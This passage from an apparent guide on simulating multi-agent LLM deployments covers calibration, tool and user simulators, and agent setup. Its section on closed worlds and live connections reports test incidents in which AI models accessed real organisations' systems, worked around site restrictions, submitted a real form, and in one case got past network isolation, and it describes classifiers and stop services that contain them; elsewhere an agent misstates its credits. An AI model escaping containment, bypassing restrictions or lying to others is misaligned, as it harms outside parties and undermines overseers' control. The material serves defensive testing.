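A sandbox takes a lot of work to build because engineers must copy the systems, protect confidential data and close every route to the outside. Developers do not always do this work. Reid and colleagues quote a description of The AI Scientist, a 2024 research agent that could run code and manage files, as having "minimal direct sandboxing in the code". Even a perfect copy reproduces only the company's side. Developers still have to simulate the suppliers and customers, who can be very unrealistic even when the software is completely realistic.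 Business software that relies on the actual date can also make it hard to simulate a year in an afternoon.

### More detail means more numbers to fit

Making a simulation as realistic as the budget allows can backfire, as Reid and colleagues explain. A more complex simulation can look more like real systems in general but be harder to calibrate, that is, to adjust so that it represents one particular deployment. An illustrative count of the numbers the manufacturer would have to supply shows the problem.

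| Part of the supply chain | Simple version | Detailed version |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | 1 product, with an average and a variability: 2 | 20 products, each with an average, a variability and 12 monthly factors: 280 |
| Links between products' demand | None | One for each pair of products: 190 |
| Supply | 1 supplier, with a price, rush surcharge, average delivery time, spread of delivery times and rate of short deliveries: 5 | The same 5 numbers for each of 3 suppliers of 40 materials: 600 |
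| Factory capacity | 1 | 1 for each product: 20 |
| **Total** | **8** | **1,090** |

The detailed version looks much more like a factory, but its rates are harder to estimate. If each supplier delivers each material once a month, three years of records contain only 36 deliveries for each combination. Even if none of the 36 fell short, the true rate of short deliveries could be anything from zero to about 8%. The company could assume that all its suppliers are equally reliable and combine their records. If none of the 4,320 deliveries fell short, it could put the rate below 0.1%. But this would replace 120 separate rates with one and remove the detail the company had added.

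The company has no records for some of the numbers. For example, nobody knows how the steel supplier would respond to an order ten times the usual size, because the company has never placed one. For the 105K error, the number describing that response may matter more than the other 1,090 combined.

A simulation with only seven adjustable numbers can still be difficult to get right. Zhao, Li and Shirado (2026), in *Model Capacity Frontier*, simulated about 12,000 people leaving a graduation ceremony in a football stadium. They varied quantities such as walking speed and the delay before leaving, and compared the results with video from two years. When they first let an LLM decide when and where people went, the crowd's direction of movement became more accurate, but its timing and position became less accurate. They later redesigned the LLM part, which improved the timing and restored the accuracy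 of the positions while keeping much of the gain in direction.

Zhao and colleagues also show how to tell a badly tuned simulation from one that lacks something essential. They try many plausible settings and look at the best combinations of results. More tuning is unlikely to help if the best settings lie at the edge of the plausible range, if the error hardly changes with the settings, or if the agents cannot perform the missing behaviour. They had two recordings of the real event for comparison, but the manufacturer has no recordings of its four agents at work.

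Agreement with past data can also mislead. In *SOCIOVERSE2* (2026), Zhang, Lin and colleagues simulated 600 German car buyers and used official registration figures to correct the simulated market shares. The corrected shares were within 0.44 percentage points, on average, of the actual monthly shares for 13 groups of brands. Because they made this correction, the researchers call the result a reconstruction and leave open how well the simulation would forecast.

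To allow for doubts about a simulation's realism, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which should be larger for more complex settings. If 2% of runs fail and the factor is 5, a company would plan for a 10% failure rate. The size of the factor is a judgement, though, and it cannot correct for a failure that never occurs in the simulation, because multiplying a rate of zero still gives zero.

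### Checking against a known result

Another advantage of a simple simulation is that someone may already know how it should turn out. Zhang and colleagues used this in SocioVerse2, a platform for simulating societies that they released in September 2026. They took ten classic agent-based models and replaced the hand-written rules with decisions by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen3-235B. The LLMs received the same observations and chose from the same actions as the rules.

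For each model, the score measured how closely the outcomes of a run matched the average of ten rule-based runs, with 1 meaning no deviation. Because the classic models involve chance, single rule-based runs scored only 0.911 on average. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.900, GPT-4o 0.898 and Qwen3-235B 0.885. Most of the deviation of about 10% in the LLM runs therefore also occurs without LLMs, though readers might have blamed the LLMs for all of it without the rule-based score.

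The LLM agents reproduced Schelling's model of segregation especially well. In this model, residents follow a simple rule: they move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even mild preferences eventually divide a neighbourhood. When the LLM agents received only the numbers that the rule uses, every resident was satisfied by step 12, the same as when residents followed the rule itself. Zhang and colleagues then described the neighbourhood in words and gave the residents traits such as patience and concern about moving costs. The same segregation emerged, but it took until step 18.

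The extra detail changed how quickly the simulation reached its endpoint but didn't change the endpoint. A sociologist interested in whether segregation occurs could leave the detail out, but a manufacturer might need it to predict whether a shortage will develop before the next monthly review.

The LLMs did worse where the task needed exact calculation. In a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, the original players follow fixed strategies and get nearly the same results each time, so every deviation by an LLM counted against it. The LLMs also had trouble with a model of flocking birds, which requires precise headings. The lowest scores came from a model of changing opinions, but the rule-based runs of that model differed from each other just as much. Order quantities are closer to the tasks that need exact calculation, so the high average offers little reassurance about them.

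The experiment included only three runs per LLM and task. The LLMs' training data probably included descriptions of Schelling's model, so their success is weaker evidence about an unfamiliar system. Agreement with Schelling's rule also does not show that real residents follow it.

The manufacturer can apply the method by replacing its procurement agent with a simple rule, such as ordering the forecast quantity minus the stock. If the warehouse still overflows, the cause is probably the forecast or the simulated world. If it overflows only with the LLM agent, the agent is worth examining. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) uses rule-based agents as a reference in this way, but warns that the settings of rule-based agents have no direct equivalent in an LLM agent. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) makes a narrower comparison, changing Schelling's model only by having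 one resident use an LLM to judge which neighbours are similar.

The reverse arrangement is also useful. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), LLMs make only strategic decisions, such as how to divide investment, while fixed rules run the market. The study draws conclusions about patterns rather than making exact forecasts. A manufacturer with an uncalibrated simulation could likewise use it to judge which of two approval rules limits losses better, without trusting its dollar estimates of those losses.

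### Starting from the failure

The most efficient way to choose a simulation's fidelity is to start with a failure that the company fears. The team lists the mechanisms that could cause or stop that failure and makes only those more realistic. If the simulation leaves out a cause, the system looks too safe. If it leaves out something that would stop the failure, the team may spend months fixing a problem that would never have occurred.

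Suppose the manufacturer is worried about the 105K error and, because it plans to add a pricing agent, about a price war with a competitor's agent. Testing for these two failures requires quite different simulations.

| Quantity | 105K error | Price war |
|---|---|---|
| Detail of the world | Stock, past orders, approval rules and a supplier that may question an order | Production costs and customers who respond to prices |
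| Action space | The real tools for checking, ordering and approving | Setting a price |
| Form of inputs | Charts from real sales reports | Prices and sales as plain numbers |
| Time scale | One pass from forecast to shipment | Dozens of price changes |
| Agents | The company's four | At least two competing pricing agents, with the same and with different models |
| People | A manager and a supplier's sales clerk | Customers, represented by a formula |

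For the chart error, Reid and colleagues recommend first testing the forecasting agent alone on charts with different styles, scales, image quality and number formats, such as "105K" and "105,000". The team can then start a sandboxed run with the wrong figure already in place and add up the cost of unnecessary materials, overtime and transport. Because the team still doesn't know how the supplier would respond, it can run the simulation once with a supplier that accepts everything and once with one that telephones to check. If the company's own safeguards stop the order in both cases, the supplier's response no longer matters much.

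The team can check its list of mechanisms by removing one and running the simulation again. Zhang and colleagues did this in two economic forecasts. Removing the household profiles from a simulation of US consumer confidence raised the average error from 1.36 to 3.48 points. In a simulation of a manufacturing index, by contrast, giving every firm the same profile changed the error in the monthly movements by a few hundredths of a point at most, but removing the firms' tendency to stay close to their previous answers added about one point to the error in the index itself. Increasing the number of households in the consumer simulation from 25,000 to 250,000 cut the error from 6.10 to 1.72, but using 500,000 lowered it only to 1.70.

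A simulation of the price war doesn't need to include purchasing software, and a small game has known results that the team can compare with its own. In an invented market, two sellers make the same product for $60 a unit. Each week, customers buy 140 units minus one for every dollar of the price, all from the cheaper seller. At a price of $100, they buy 40 units and the sellers' combined weekly profit is $1,600, the highest possible. At $60, the profit is zero. Prices that fall towards $60 indicate a price war, while prices that stay near $100 may mean that the agents have stopped competing, which is bad for customers and possibly illegal.

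The time scale, however, has to be realistic. If the agents start at $100 and take turns undercutting each other by 2%, the price is $60.35 after 25 changes and falls below cost on the 26th. At one change a day, this takes nearly four weeks, so a manager who reviews prices every Monday has several chances to intervene. At one change an hour, it takes 26 hours, so if the price war starts on Monday afternoon, the price falls below cost before the next review.

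## Building the environment: world state, tools and simulated people

Once the manufacturer has chosen what to make realistic, its engineers have to build the simulated world. It must keep a record of its current state, including the materials in the warehouse, the open orders and the money spent so far. It must show each agent the part of the state that the agent would see at work. The state must change in response to what agents do, and also when they do nothing, because customers keep buying and machines keep breaking down.

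In symbols, let s be the state at the start of a simulated day. Agent i sees gᵢ(s), its own view of the state, and responds with an action aᵢ. The state on the next morning is

s′ = f(s, a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄, e)

where e stands for the day's outside events, such as a late truck. Most of the programming goes into f, but a mistake in g can spoil a test just as thoroughly. If all four agents can read the whole state, the procurement agent sees actual customer orders beside the forecast and may catch the 105K error, which it could not do in the company. If its view leaves out last year's purchases, which the real purchasing system displays, the agent loses a chance to catch the error. Some facts, such as how much the steel supplier can really produce, belong in the state but in no agent's view.

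An invented example shows how f works. The warehouse has room for 20,000 kits of materials and holds 4,000, and the factory uses 160 each working day. The procurement agent orders 105,000 kits, which arrive ten working days later. By then the factory has used 1,600, so the record should show 107,400 kits, or 87,400 more than fit. A programmer who planned only for normal orders may have written no rule for this case, and the program might then store the surplus at no cost, which would hide most of the damage. The engineers have to decide whether the drivers turn back or the company rents more space, and what each costs.

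Engineers also have to decide the order of events within a simulated day. Suppose the planning and logistics agents both try to book the last free truck. If the program carries out requests as they arrive, the agent whose model answers faster gets the truck, so a busy server can change the result of the run. The program can avoid this by collecting the day's requests first and then applying a fixed priority. But that is the wrong choice if the real booking system is first come, first served and the engineers want to know which agent usually loses out.

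The virtual town Emergence World keeps its state in a database, and its weather and daylight change by themselves. Akkil and colleagues could check agents' claims against the database. When an agent told others that it had no credits, the ledger showed its real balance.

A world stored in a database can still be inconsistent. In the town with mixed models, the agents proposed to create a new member called Lux. The town hall's records listed the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared on the roster of residents. The survivors acted on the town hall's records, spending several days preparing for the arrival and publishing a letter of welcome. The manufacturer would have the same problem if one table listed an order as delivered but the stock never rose. A daily check that the stock equals the previous day's stock plus deliveries minus use would catch this.

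### Rules, fitted models and narrators

Engineers can write f in three ways, and most environments mix them. The simplest is a rule written by hand, such as "a standard order arrives after ten days". Such a rule is easy to read, takes almost no compute to run, and gives the same answer every time, but its accuracy is limited by what its author knows about suppliers.

The second is a model fitted to data. Suppose the company's past orders ranged from 8,000 to 14,000 kits, and a line fitted to the records gives a delivery time of 6 days plus half a day per thousand kits. For an order of 10,500 kits, the line gives about 11 days, which is probably close. For 105,000 kits, it gives 58.5 days, but no past order supports that number. The program returns both answers in the same format, so the output doesn't show that the second is a guess. Engineers can have the program flag every request outside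 the range of the data.

A language model acting as narrator, like Concordia's game master, can also handle requests that no rule or data set covers, such as the procurement agent asking to cancel half an order in return for a longer contract. But without a separate record of the stock, the narrator has only the text so far to work from. Each reply is sampled to fit that text, and nothing forces the numbers to balance. If the narrator gives the stock as 4,000 kits on Monday and the logistics agent asks again on Thursday, the answer may be 4,000, the correct 3,520, or something else. Once Monday's text has dropped out of the model's context, or a summary has left the figure out, the model can only produce a plausible number.

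Contradictions in the environment do more harm when there are several agents. The planning agent and the logistics agent may ask about the stock in separate calls, get different answers and then argue about which is right. In the records this looks like a coordination failure, although the environment caused it.

A separate record of state, like Concordia's grounded variables, prevents this because the narrator no longer sets the numbers. When the agent asks to cancel, the narrator only translates the request into a proposed change in a fixed format, such as "cancel order 118, fee $2,000". Ordinary code checks that order 118 exists and has not shipped, then changes the record or refuses. The narrator then writes the supplier's reply based on the outcome. On Thursday, code reads the stock from the record, so both agents get 3,520.

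The narrator can still misstate an outcome when it writes the reply, so agents should get quantities from a tool that reads the record directly. The simulation can also contradict facts that the record doesn't contain. If a simulated sales clerk promises a discount on the next order and the record has no field for promises, the clerk may deny having made the promise a week later. A real clerk might do the same, but the engineers would want to choose whether the simulated one does.

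### Standing in for tools

Agents get much of their information about the world through tools. If the company cannot run a copy of a service, it needs a tool simulator, a model or program that answers the agent's calls in the service's place. OpenAI has run the largest test of one so far, using coding agents, which can make hundreds of tool calls in a single task. Many of these calls depend on things outside the conversation, such as project files or a server's reply.

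Williams and colleagues had another language model write the tools' responses. They explain that exactly rebuilding everything outside the conversation is often infeasible, and that an unreleased model with access to the live systems could leak data or damage files during the test meant to predict such harm.

They used about 120,000 records of work that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had done for the company's own employees with GPT-5.4. A newer model, GPT-5.5, did the last turn of the work again, and a copy of GPT-5.4 answered its tool calls. This simulator had four aids:

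- **The original record.** If GPT-5.5 made the same call as its predecessor, the simulator could return the same result, and it could adapt the result for a similar call. The record also allowed it to reproduce temporary failures, such as a lost connection. These matter because models often misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly.
- **The matching codebase.** The simulator had the project's files as they stood at the time, in an isolated container. It could run many commands there and return the real output.
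- **A database of past calls.** Responses from other conversations showed what each tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only services.** The simulator could look things up on the network without changing anything.

To measure realism, Williams and colleagues showed a judge model, also based on GPT-5.4, a real and a simulated version of the last turn in random order and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated version in 11.6% of cases without the aids and 49.5% with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid helped on its own, and combining them helped more.

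In a further check, GPT-5.4 redid its own work with the simulator. Its rates of misbehaviour matched those in the real records "just about, within error bars", according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). This result is more useful for planning a deployment because it compares the agent's actions rather than the look of the text.

The 49.5% shows only that one judge could not tell the two versions apart. That judge was the same model as the simulator, so it may miss the simulator's flaws. The researchers also tuned the simulator's and judge's prompts against each other over eight rounds. A different model, or an engineer who knows the system, might do better than chance.

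A realistic response can also be wrong. If the stock is 2,400 kits and a simulator returns 4,200 in the correct format, a judge who doesn't know the stock level has no reason to object, but the procurement agent will order too little. Running commands in the real codebase reduces this risk for code, but not for a tool call that depends on a supplier's current workload.

The two versions the judge compared differed only in the final turn, so the test doesn't measure small errors that build up over weeks of simulated work. Each record also came from a single conversation, whereas the manufacturer's simulator would have to give consistent answers to four agents, which is a reason to back it with a shared record of state.

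The fourth aid, which looks the most powerful, is to let the simulator read the original last turn, the same text that the judge compared with the simulated one. Williams and colleagues note that this helps less when the new model takes a very different path. The manufacturer is deploying its four agents for the first time, so it has no original turn to supply. It can still supply rough equivalents of the other three aids: a copy of its purchasing database, a log of requests its staff have sent to suppliers' systems, and saved price lists.

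### People in the loop

Simulated people are harder to check than tools because there is no codebase to run. Most of the evidence comes from τ-bench, a benchmark of 165 customer-service tasks, 115 for a shop and 50 for an airline. In each task, an agent deals with a customer, looks things up and changes orders or bookings in a database. The environment is rule-based and judges success mainly by whether the database ends up in the expected state. A language model normally plays the customer, but in 2026 two research teams used people instead.

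Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer across all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. They then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks. GPT-5.2 was the agent in every conversation. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest.

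The transcripts suggest that this is because simulated customers seldom made the agent deal with missing information or annoyance. They gave their name, email address and order number at once, while people tended to say they needed help with a return and wait for questions. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages contained polite phrases, compared with 15.3% of people's messages. Only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. People also complained more sharply when the conversation went badly.

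More capable models did not reliably simulate customers better. On an index from 0 to 100 that combines behaviour, the agent's success and ratings of the agent, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate users or humans erred in the opposite direction, with success rates below 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the task instructions. At least one of the four sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. A prompt based on the study's findings made GPT-5-mini more human in some respects but lowered its index score from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks.

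The second study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), first changed only the simulated customer. GPT-4o, as the agent, succeeded on 67.0% of the 115 shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Each figure averages three runs with a standard deviation of more than 3 points, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The newer model may also have seen the tasks in its training data. Still, a 9-point difference is large enough to make one agent look better than another when only the customer has changed.

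Seshadri and colleagues then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. They had run the agent five times on each task with a simulated customer, and chosen three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. The simulated average was therefore 50% by construction. With American participants the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, which looks close.

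The closeness comes largely from errors that cancel out. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, but with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five. Across all levels, the simulated rate was off by an average of 15.1 points.

Some of the error on the hardest tasks may come from how the tasks were sorted. An agent that solves a task one time in five will fail all five trial runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The task then lands in the "never" group, and its success rate would probably rise on a second try, whoever played the customer. Zhou and colleagues largely avoided this by defining difficulty as the average over all their simulators. On their version of the measure, GPT-4o as the customer was off by 9.6 points, while separate groups of people differed from one another by 8.1. Yet GPT-4o's style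 of communication was among the less human of the simulators, so a simulator can produce nearly the right success rate while talking quite unlike a customer.

Both studies found that simulated customers are too polite and that, on average, general-purpose models make the agent look better than it is. Their results differ on hard tasks, where Seshadri and colleagues found that simulation made the agent look worse. The studies also used different agents and tasks, so neither result disproves the other. Subtracting ten points from every simulated success rate would not correct the problem, because it would increase the error on some tasks.

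Agents also failed for different reasons with simulated customers than with people. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with each. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones, where the customer had more often misunderstood or left something out. A team that worked only from simulated failures would spend its time on the agent's execution and might never improve how the agent handles confused customers.

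Results also depend on who the users are. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of American participants who spoke Standard American English but with 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English, and the simulated customer represented the second group less accurately. The final state of the database is also an imperfect measure of success. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark had marked as failures.

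Neither team studied managers who approve purchases or clerks who sell steel, and Zhou and colleagues warn against assuming that their results apply to other settings. An overly cooperative simulated manager would approve the manufacturer's order for 105,000 kits. An overly attentive one would read every request in full and catch a mistake that a busy person might approve. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing broadly with simulators, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people. A manufacturer can do this by having its own managers spend an hour answering some of the requests that the simulated manager received.

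### Closed worlds and live connections

Everything described so far could run offline. In Emergence World, Akkil and colleagues linked the town to New York's weather, news services and, within limits, the internet, so the agents had to deal with events that no designer had written.

Live data makes runs harder to compare. If the price of steel jumps during the second run, engineers cannot tell whether the new approval rule or the price changed what the agents ordered. Akkil and colleagues gave all five towns the same schedule of weather and news, and their platform lets operators turn off the live sources.

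A live connection can also let an agent affect systems outside the simulation, as both Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026. In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had accessed the systems of three real organisations during internal tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a closed simulation, but a configuration error had left the internet open, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*. In September, Anthropic added that the models had tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that they were on the real internet. A simulation therefore has to contain an agent's actions regardless of what the agent believes about its environment.

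Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* summarises a second disclosure, made on 9 October. During evaluations and internal use, models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by government agencies. In most cases, they had worked around a restriction when they should have stopped. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

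Some of these cases involved ordinary office work. One model was given a practice version of a government form, but the practice version did not load or the model accidentally closed it, and the model submitted the real form instead. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was told to stop before the final step of a form but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. A procurement agent could make either mistake with a purchase order. Read-only access would not have prevented every incident. In two cases the models only retrieved data, but it was data the public has to pay for.

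On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training got past its network isolation and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. This account comes from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's 18 November safety statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and contains them with barriers including restricted sandboxes, virtual machines and network limits. Campbell (2026) reported the decision to cut off live access on 23 October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The same day, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the replacement as "an offline world".

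Both companies also added ways to intervene. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment or for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's Control Room is a central service that must authorise every request a research job makes to a model. It cuts off further output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the service denies all requests if it fails.

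Thirty-five seconds is quick for a training job that lasts weeks, but an agent can place an order with one call, and stopping the model does not recall a message it has already sent. A classifier can act in time but may fail to recognise the attempt. For the manufacturer, the safest arrangement is still an environment in which the call cannot reach a real system.

These incidents involved laboratories that test some of the most capable models, partly on hacking tasks, so they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary procurement agent would cause trouble. OpenAI still allows live connections once a model is in internal use. Employees can then let it reach the wider internet and company systems, with more reliance on monitoring. The manufacturer can likewise keep the simulation closed and wait until the supervised pilot to allow live connections.

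A closed world can still contain realistic news and prices. The engineers can save a year of steel prices, weather and port delays, then release each item on the matching simulated day, so that every run receives identical data. If possible, they should choose a period after the models' training data ends, because a model that has read about a past steel shortage may prepare for it.

### The manufacturer's environment

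For the 105K error, the manufacturer's record of state could look like this.

| Part of the state | Agents that can see it | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to date, shown to the agent as charts in reports | Forecasting | Customers' orders |
| Stock, past purchases and open orders | Procurement; planning sees stock and delivery dates only | Orders, deliveries and daily use |
| Production schedule, shifts and machine faults | Planning | Plans and breakdowns |
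| Trucks and warehouse space | Logistics | Bookings, shipments and deliveries |
| Money committed and approvals pending | Each agent for its own requests | Orders, overtime, bookings and managers' decisions |
| The supplier's true capacity and workload | None | Outside events |

Hand-written rules track the stock, the money and the calendar, because these have to balance exactly. Models fitted to the company's records generate ordinary customer demand and delivery times, and the program flags any request outside the range of those records. A language model writes the emails from the supplier's sales clerk and the manager, but code determines what they agree to.

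Code can sample the manager's decision from past approvals, matching how long requests usually wait and how often managers question unusually large ones. If unusually large requests are too rare to estimate a rate, the team can try both extremes, as it does with the supplier.

Each day, the program first records deliveries, sales and breakdowns, then shows each agent its view of the state. The agents submit their requests, and the program checks them and applies them together, except for truck bookings, which it handles in order of arrival because the real system does. It then saves a copy of the whole state so that the engineers can return to any day.

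The computers that run the simulation cannot reach the internet and hold no real passwords or payment details, and the suppliers' addresses are invented. If the practice order form breaks, the agent receives an error message, and the program never falls back on the real form.

The engineers can test all this before they connect any agents. With the invented figures from the start of this section and nobody placing orders, the 4,000 kits should run out after 25 working days, and the factory should then stop instead of driving the stock below zero. A scripted order for 105,000 kits should fill the warehouse and produce a bill for the 87,400 that do not fit. If a script inside the simulation tries to contact an outside address, the attempt should fail.

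## Reproducing the agents, their communication and their safeguards

Once the environment is in place, the engineers can connect the four agents, their channels and their safeguards. Each part has to match the planned deployment because, as Reid and colleagues point out, a team that rewords a prompt or adds a tool is in effect testing a different agent.

### The agents as deployed

A smaller model from the same family costs less per run, but it may make different choices from the model a team plans to deploy. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between New York hotels in thousands of tasks, then estimated from the choices how much each model would pay for one more point in a hotel's review score. At a rate of $250 a night, the estimate was $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano. A company that simulated its procurement agent with Nano and then deployed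 the full model could badly misjudge how often the agent would pick an expensive supplier. The dollar amounts depend on how the prompt presents the options and may not apply to procurement, but the gap between models of one family is wide enough that teams shouldn't assume one can substitute for another.

Providers sometimes update the model behind a general name, so the company should also request a dated version and write it down.

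An extra tool can affect an agent even if the agent rarely uses it. For instance, a procurement agent that can cancel orders may place them sooner. Some scaffolds also show an agent only some of its tools at a time. In Emergence World, about 40 tools appeared only when an agent's recent reasoning made them relevant, and others only in certain places. A simulation that lists every tool from the start makes the agent's task easier.

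The context limit is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Suppose the limit is 200,000 tokens and the procurement agent's work adds 6,000 a day. The context fills up on the 34th working day, and the scaffold then has to drop or summarise old text. A summary could shorten "105K, not yet confirmed" to "105K" and lose the fact that the figure is unconfirmed. A 30-day simulation would end before this could happen. If the engineers lower the limit to 50,000 tokens to save money, the simulated agent reaches it on the ninth day, while the deployed agent reaches its limit on the 34th.

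Finally, sampling settings affect how closely the simulated agents match the deployed ones. The temperature determines how strongly a model favours its most likely next token. Engineers often set it to zero to make runs more repeatable, but if the deployed agents will run at a higher temperature, the simulation will show too little of their less likely behaviour. Many models also have a setting for how much they reason before answering, and lowering it to save compute changes the agent too.

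### Starting memory

Akkil and colleagues gave each agent in Emergence World three kinds of memory. The software kept a time-stamped record of events that the agent could search. The agent also wrote a diary summarising its experience and had a file on every other agent, with the two agents' past dealings and a level of trust.

Suppose the manufacturer's procurement agent has similar memories when the forecast of 105,000 units arrives. If they hold three years of orders between 8,000 and 14,000 kits, the agent may question the figure, whereas empty memories would give it no reason to. But a long memory can also make the agent less careful. If it contains thirty accurate forecasts and a diary entry calling the forecasting agent reliable, the procurement agent may order without checking.

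The right starting memory therefore depends on which moment of the deployment the team wants to predict. On launch day, the agents will start empty unless the company loads its records. To predict the sixth month, the team needs six months of memories, which it can get in several ways:

- **Company records.** The orders and prices are real, but human staff wrote the notes, and the records contain no dealings with the other three agents.
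- **A warm-up.** The team runs the simulation for six simulated months, saves the memories and begins its test runs from there. The agents have written these memories themselves, but flaws in the environment carry over. If the simulated supplier never delivered late, the agent will have recorded that it is dependable.
- **A pilot.** These memories come from real business, but they arrive late in the project and reflect the pilot's closer supervision.

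One warm-up is not enough, because a different one could leave the agents with different habits and opinions. The team could sensibly test an empty memory and several warm-ups, and record why it chose them. If the results hardly differ, the choice of memory matters little for the failure being tested.

The engineers also have to make the agent's memories match the simulated environment. If the agent's notes mention an open order, the purchasing database must contain it, and no note may describe anything after the simulated start date. When the company later upgrades the model, the new model will use notes that the old one wrote, so the team should test that combination too.

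### Who can reach whom

Four agents have 12 possible one-way channels, since each can write to three others. The manufacturer may use only some of them. If the forecasting agent reports only to procurement and planning, the logistics agent receives a request for trucks but never sees the forecast of the surge. If engineers put all four agents in one group chat for convenience, the logistics agent could raise objections in the simulation that it would have no chance to raise once deployed.

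*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, that makes such rules explicit. Assistant agents buy for customers, service agents sell for businesses, and a central server carries everything between them. The protocol has five actions: searching for businesses, sending text, sending an order proposal, paying, and fetching new messages. Only service agents can send proposals, and only assistant agents can search or pay, so contact begins with the customer.

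A proposal in this market lists items, quantities and prices in fixed fields. This avoids confusion about what a business is offering, but it also drops any information that has no field. If the manufacturer's forecast message has a field for quantity but none for doubts, "about 105K, chart hard to read" reaches the procurement agent as 105,000.

Agents also communicate through shared databases, which can be out of date. If the planning agent's stock report refreshes every night, the agent works all day from the previous night's figures. A simulation that lets it read the live record would not reproduce any mistakes the delay causes.

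Messages can get lost, and software usually resends them. Suppose the supplier's system accepts an order for 10,500 kits but its confirmation never arrives. A minute later, the company's software repeats the order. If the supplier's system recognises the order number, it ignores the repeat. Otherwise, it accepts a second order and the supplier ships 21,000 kits. To reproduce this, the engineers need the real rules that the company's software uses for retries and the supplier's system uses for duplicates, and a rate of lost messages taken from the logs.

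The simulation has to reproduce reply delays in simulated time. A language model playing a supplier's clerk may reply in four seconds, while the real clerk takes anywhere from five minutes to two days. The simulation can draw a delay from the company's email records and hold the model's reply until that much simulated time has passed.

### Acting in turn or all at once

If a steel delivery is late, the procurement agent can buy a rush replacement at a high price, and the planning agent can switch the factory to products that don't need steel. If both act at once, the company pays for steel it no longer needs, but if they act in turn, the second agent can see what the first has done.

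A much simpler simulation showed how much the timing of agents' updates can change a result. In 1992, Nowak and May placed players on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours. After every round, each player copied the highest scorer in its neighbourhood. Cooperators and defectors (players who betray the others) both survived indefinitely, in shifting patterns. Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, reran this on a 99 × 99 grid with a single defector in the centre. When all players updated at once, the same patterns appeared. When they updated one at a time, every player was defecting within about a hundred generations.

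To illustrate the mechanism, suppose two cooperators earn 1 point each from a game, a defector earns 1.9 points from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0. Each player plays its eight neighbours and, as in the original, itself.

Along a straight border between the two groups, each defector scores 5.7 from its three cooperating neighbours. Each cooperator on the border scores 6 from its five cooperating neighbours and itself. If they all update at the same time, the whole front row of defectors copies the cooperators, and the border stays straight as it moves forward.

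If only one defector in that row switches, the defectors on either side of it each gain a fourth cooperating neighbour, which raises their scores to 7.6. No cooperator next to the new one scores more than 7, so the new cooperator switches back at its next update. Defectors at the corner of a block have five cooperating neighbours and score 9.5, more than a cooperator's maximum of 9. Defection therefore spreads from the corners under either rule, and cooperation returns along the sides only when the defectors there all switch at once.

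Huberman and Glance argued that people and animals rarely all act at the same moment, so the cooperators may have survived only because the program updated every player at once. They also let players update one at a time using outdated scores, and found that longer delays led to more cooperation. Adding a delay to a simulation can therefore make the outcome better as well as worse.

Others disputed how general the problem was. Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 that their essential results also held in continuous time. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008) reports that later studies reinforced this view, although in a related game, updating players one at a time sometimes raised cooperation and sometimes lowered it. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) found that the timing of updates rarely matters, and that the exceptions are mostly in one group of games,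 which includes the one Huberman and Glance studied. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (Park, Nowak and Hilbe, 2022) found that when two players meet repeatedly and take turns, cooperation still evolves under a wide range of conditions.

Timing will probably not reverse most results, but nobody can tell in advance which ones it will reverse. The manufacturer can find out by running the same configuration under both rules.

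### The first offer to arrive

With LLM agents, the order of messages can determine which business makes the sale. Bansal and colleagues used invented restaurants and building contractors in their market, with either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses. A restaurant customer might want a particular dish, outdoor seating and live music, and the assistant had to find the cheapest business that met every requirement. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

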